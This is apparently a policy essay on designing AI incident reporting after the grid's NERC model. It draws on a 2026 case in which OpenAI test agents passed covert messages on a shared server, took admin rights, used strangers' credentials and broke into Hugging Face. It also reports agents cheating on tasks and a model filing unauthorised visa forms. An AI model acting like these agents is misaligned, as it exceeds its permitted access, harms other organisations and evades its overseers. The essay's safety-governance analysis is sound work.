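| 1 | An agent breaks a limit without getting into other systems | 12 May: an agent leaves a note on the package server for other agents | Nothing, unless the regulator asks |
| 2 | An agent gets into other systems inside the developer | 26 June: agents gain administrator rights on the server | Data preservation and a brief report |
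| 3 | An agent acts without permission on someone else's account or system | 26 May: agents use other people's exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face | The developer tells the owner and writes a full analysis |
| 4 | Agents take control of another organisation's systems | 11–13 July: the break-in | Independent investigation |
| 5 | The developer cannot regain control, or can do so only at extreme cost | None | Government emergency response |

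Level 5 follows the 2026 International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control, which *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts.

The levels did not rise steadily, because agents had acted on Hugging Face accounts a month before they took over OpenAI's server. OpenAI has no evidence that the May activity was connected to the July break-in. OpenAI would probably have filed the late May event at level 1 or 2 and raised it to 3 after tracing what the agents did online, so the level would have to be provisional, like the grid's categories.

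### Two incidents that fit badly

The 20 visa applications that an Anthropic model filed on a live government website would be level 3, because the model acted on someone else's system without permission. That is the same level as using strangers' credentials, which seems too high. Anyone can fill in a visa form, the department processed none of the 20, and a full analysis seems like a lot of work for so little damage. But lowering the level for honest mistakes would require deciding whether the model knew the site was real, which is the kind of question the triggers are meant to avoid. It is probably better to keep the high level and let the regulator ask for less analysis, as NERC's planning teams can.

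The number of incidents is also unclear, because the model filed applications in two separate months. Sidhu and colleagues list how to count repeated failures as an open problem. European financial firms must combine computer incidents that have the same root cause, but a company may not know the cause when the first notice is due. The developer could file separate notices and merge them after the analysis.

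The second test case is the wave of non-consensual fake images made with Grok, xAI's chatbot, at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour. Users asked for the images and the model supplied them, so no agent exceeded its operator's limits and none of the triggers applies. The incident would get no rating, even though it was far worse for the people pictured than 20 unprocessed forms.

A harm scale works only slightly better. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tested this and nine other incidents against eight criteria for deciding which ones need an international response. A single image might score 2 or 3 out of 5. The whole episode scored 3 in several types of harm but did not reach 4 in any, and the scale had no way to combine the scores. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events in which the AI's role was clear, but they flagged the images only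 when related cases were grouped.

Gomez and colleagues propose monitoring the rate of harm that builds up through ordinary use and acting when that rate changes abnormally, as banks do with fraud losses. But a new product has no normal rate, so regulators would have to set the first limits by judgement. This kind of harm needs its own reporting channel and should not be on the illustrative scale.

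### Keeping the evidence

When OpenAI's responders rebuilt the package server in July, they wiped the agents' message board without knowing it was important. They had kept a copy of the old server's storage, so the messages may have survived, but a team in a hurry could easily have deleted everything.

An automatic preservation order at level 2 and above would remove that risk. It would cover the agents' messages, actions and written reasoning, the server's access records, and the test settings. It would also cover the organisation's records, such as those showing who received each alert and who decided to let the run continue. Sidhu and colleagues argue that investigators need both the technical and the organisational context.

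The developer would send the regulator a list of the data it holds and the dates covered, so the regulator would learn early if part of the record was missing. NERC reserves its formal holds for larger events, but AI developers should preserve data for smaller ones too, because the July break-in grew out of events that looked minor at the time.

Weights are harder to handle. A developer may want to delete a dangerous model, but investigators may need to run it again, and a stored copy could be stolen. OpenAI moved the affected models into restricted storage and stopped using them. The order could require both steps and forbid deletion until the inquiry ends.

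### Finding the causes

OpenAI blames four patterns in the agents' behaviour: cheating on tasks, persisting with seemingly impossible ones, communicating without permission, and adopting one another's goals. An engineer trained in the grid's method would treat most of these as descriptions of the failure and ask what produced them. The company's own findings suggest some answers:

| Cause group | What went wrong |
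|---|---|
| Task design | No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and agents rarely gave up |
| Training | A training run rewarded agents that probed their environment for hidden files and weak points |
| Access | Many separate runs used the same credentials for the package server |
| Monitoring | OpenAI had mostly monitored agents' reasoning in internal coding work, not in research runs |
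| Communication | Staff who had seen the message board did not alert the leaders who handled the July incident |
| Decision | Responders let the test continue on 27 June and restarted testing on 7 July |

People disagree about which causes matter most. IANS Research's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasizes incident response. Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI*, quotes a security specialist who blames the people who designed the experiment, lowered the guardrails and kept it running. OpenAI is still reviewing its own process, so a regulator would have the most questions left about the last two rows. Without a set process, officials had to request this information one by one. CyberScoop reports that 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI for more details and that Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena.

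*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) divides the cause between the agent and its surroundings. The chance that an agent escapes on a given attempt is the chance that it tries something out of bounds, multiplied by the chance that the boundary fails. If an agent tries something out of bounds on one attempt in 50 and the boundary fails one time in 20, it escapes on one attempt in 1,000. Over 1,000 attempts, if nothing else stops it, the chance that it escapes at least once is about 63%.

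If the same agent also gives up on nine attempts in 1,000 and cannot solve the task, its chance of ever escaping falls to about 10% (1 ÷ (1 + 9)), however long it is allowed to run. This assumes that the chances stay constant, which Bouke warns they may not.

Bouke's point about stopping fits the evidence. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to be discussed. This may be partly because agents spent longer on hard tasks. But Bouke also cites a separate benchmark in which letting agents abort a task cut their cheating from 54% to 9%.

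### The lesson and the alert

A lesson for other developers, written in NERC's style, might read:

> Agents that were meant to work alone used a shared software server to exchange messages, and later to reach the internet. They were working on tasks that no earlier model had solved. Staff noticed the messages weeks before the agents broke into another company's systems, but the warning did not reach the people who could stop the test. Developers should check whether agents can write to any service that other agents can read, give each run its own credentials, and let agents report that a task is impossible. Developers should not restart a test until someone has explained the earlier event.

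Many of NERC's lessons do not name the faulty product, but this one should name it once the manufacturer has a fix, because other developers would first want to know whether they run the same server. OpenAI reported the first flaw to the manufacturer on 6 July.

A lesson published months later would have been too late to help other companies with the same weakness. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed, in the weeks after the attack, that their models had hacked real systems during testing. In late July, a regulator could have alerted every frontier developer and asked whether its agents could reach any shared service, whether it had searched its past runs for similar behaviour, and what it had found. If every developer had been required to answer within two weeks, the regulator would have known by mid-August how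 common the problem was.

### Whether AI incidents are more like cyber attacks than blackouts

The loss of a power plant shows on everyone's meters, but nobody outside OpenAI could have seen agents leaving notes on its server. Another company could notice the agents only once they attacked Hugging Face, which announced a security incident on 16 July. Neither company yet knew whose agents were responsible. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that they had already been cancelled.

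AI incidents are much more like the grid's cyber incidents than its outages in how they are found and reported. Companies find them by searching their own logs and have to decide what counts as an attempt, and the details may help the next attacker. If regulators copy only the reporting rule for outages, they may get as few reports as the grid did for cyber incidents, which was 17 in five years.

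The comparison is weaker on causes. A utility rarely learns much about what its attacker was thinking, whereas OpenAI had the agents' written reasoning and could run the model again. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI's tests showed that the tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than 100-fold under the settings used in ChatGPT. AI developers can therefore test explanations in ways few hacking victims can. The cause more closely resembles that of the 2016 loss of solar power in California, where many inverters shared one faulty setting. Copies of one AI model can also all fail in the same way, and one correction may fix them all.

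Outside inspectors could partly replace the missing neighbours. After the Three Mile Island accident, Ortega notes, the nuclear regulator placed at least two staff at every plant. Placing two inspectors at each of nine frontier developers would take only 18 people. They could not read every log, but they could attend incident reviews and ask why nobody had filed a notice. Developers would probably resist because the inspectors would learn commercial and security secrets. Inspectors who spend years inside the same companies might also become too sympathetic to them.

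### Which grid features would transfer

Wei and Heim describe reporting systems by seven design choices. These are the grid's choices for ordinary disturbances, beside those of the illustrative scheme:

| Choice | Grid | Illustrative AI scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning and accountability, through the same regional bodies | Learning; a separate office punishes failure to report |
| Who reports, and to whom | Companies to NERC and the Department of Energy | Developers, victims and outside researchers to one agency |
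| Type of incident | Disturbances, with most cyber attacks under another standard | Safety and security on one form |
| How far the risk had gone | Mostly events above a size threshold | Any breach of an agent's limits, harmful or not |
| Enforcement | Mandatory notice, voluntary analysis | Mandatory notice; mandatory analysis from level 3 |
| Anonymity | Confidential | Confidential for companies, anonymous for employees |
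| What happens next | Lessons, alerts and sometimes penalties | The same, with checks that developers made the fixes |

The single form matters because some incidents don't fit the distinction that Wei and Heim, like most specialists, make between AI safety (protecting people from the system) and AI security (protecting the system from people). The July breach was a safety failure for OpenAI and a security failure for Hugging Face. OpenAI concluded that such behaviour does not always fit either category.

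**Observable triggers** would transfer best. Companies exploit vague rules and rules with loopholes, as Wei and Heim show with an example from data protection. Some states did not require companies to report a data breach if the stolen data was encrypted, so companies stayed silent even when thieves had also taken the key. States that closed the loophole saw 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches. Gomez and colleagues find a good precedent in public health, where countries must report even a single case of smallpox. A list of triggers goes out of date, as the grid's did when solar power grew, so the agency would need the power to add to it quickly.

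**Separating notification from analysis** could be applied to AI with almost no change. OpenAI published its technical report about five weeks after connecting its agents to the breach, and no developer could have produced that report in a day. But analysis should be compulsory for serious AI events, because the developer may be the only one that knows what happened.

Near-miss categories are more important for AI than for the grid, because there have been few AI disasters to learn from. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. A purely voluntary channel would be risky. Pilots and other aviation staff have sent more than two million reports to NASA's confidential reporting system, but when railways copied it, only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would do better, since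 they compete and have been reluctant to share technical details. Near misses will be hard to distinguish from ordinary model mistakes, so the monthly count of blocked attempts may differ a lot between companies for reasons unrelated to safety.

**Cause codes** are worth adopting early, but in a simple form. NERC can find patterns among hundreds of events, while Bouke found only 22 documented agent incidents between January 2025 and September 2026. Sorting even these few showed that in 20 the surroundings allowed the agent's out-of-bounds action to take effect, and in 13 the agent kept going when it could have stopped. Five reports did not mention stopping behaviour, an omission that a standard form would have prevented. Half a dozen broad groups would be enough for now. Sidhu and colleagues warn that detailed categories go out of date, and that a set based on the technology of ten years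 ago would put most of today's incidents under "other".

**Mandatory replies to alerts** might work better for AI than they do on the grid, because a regulator could read every answer from a handful of developers and phone any that were late, while NERC has to chase hundreds of plant owners. But replies alone would not make anyone act, so an AI regulator would also need some power to require a fix. Ortega would let the government order changes at every relevant developer after an investigation, a much stronger power than a reporting system needs.

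**Confidential handling** transfers only in part. NERC can keep a utility anonymous because it has many registered entities, but there are so few frontier developers that competitors could often guess which one an anonymous lesson described. A promise of confidentiality would therefore have to cover how others may use a report, as well as the company's name. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. A regulator should still publish how many reports it received and what it did about them. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, a review of governance arrangements, lists published records of how officials handled specific incidents as one of its criteria for reporting systems.

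**Industry drafting** is the part of the grid's process that would work least well for AI. Developers know far more than officials about how agents fail, so the agency should use their engineers to design forms, write the cause groups and check whether a trigger is practical. But there are only a few developers, and they compete with each other, so they should not vote on which of their own failures to disclose. The agency should write the triggers and the severity scale itself and publish the developers' objections.
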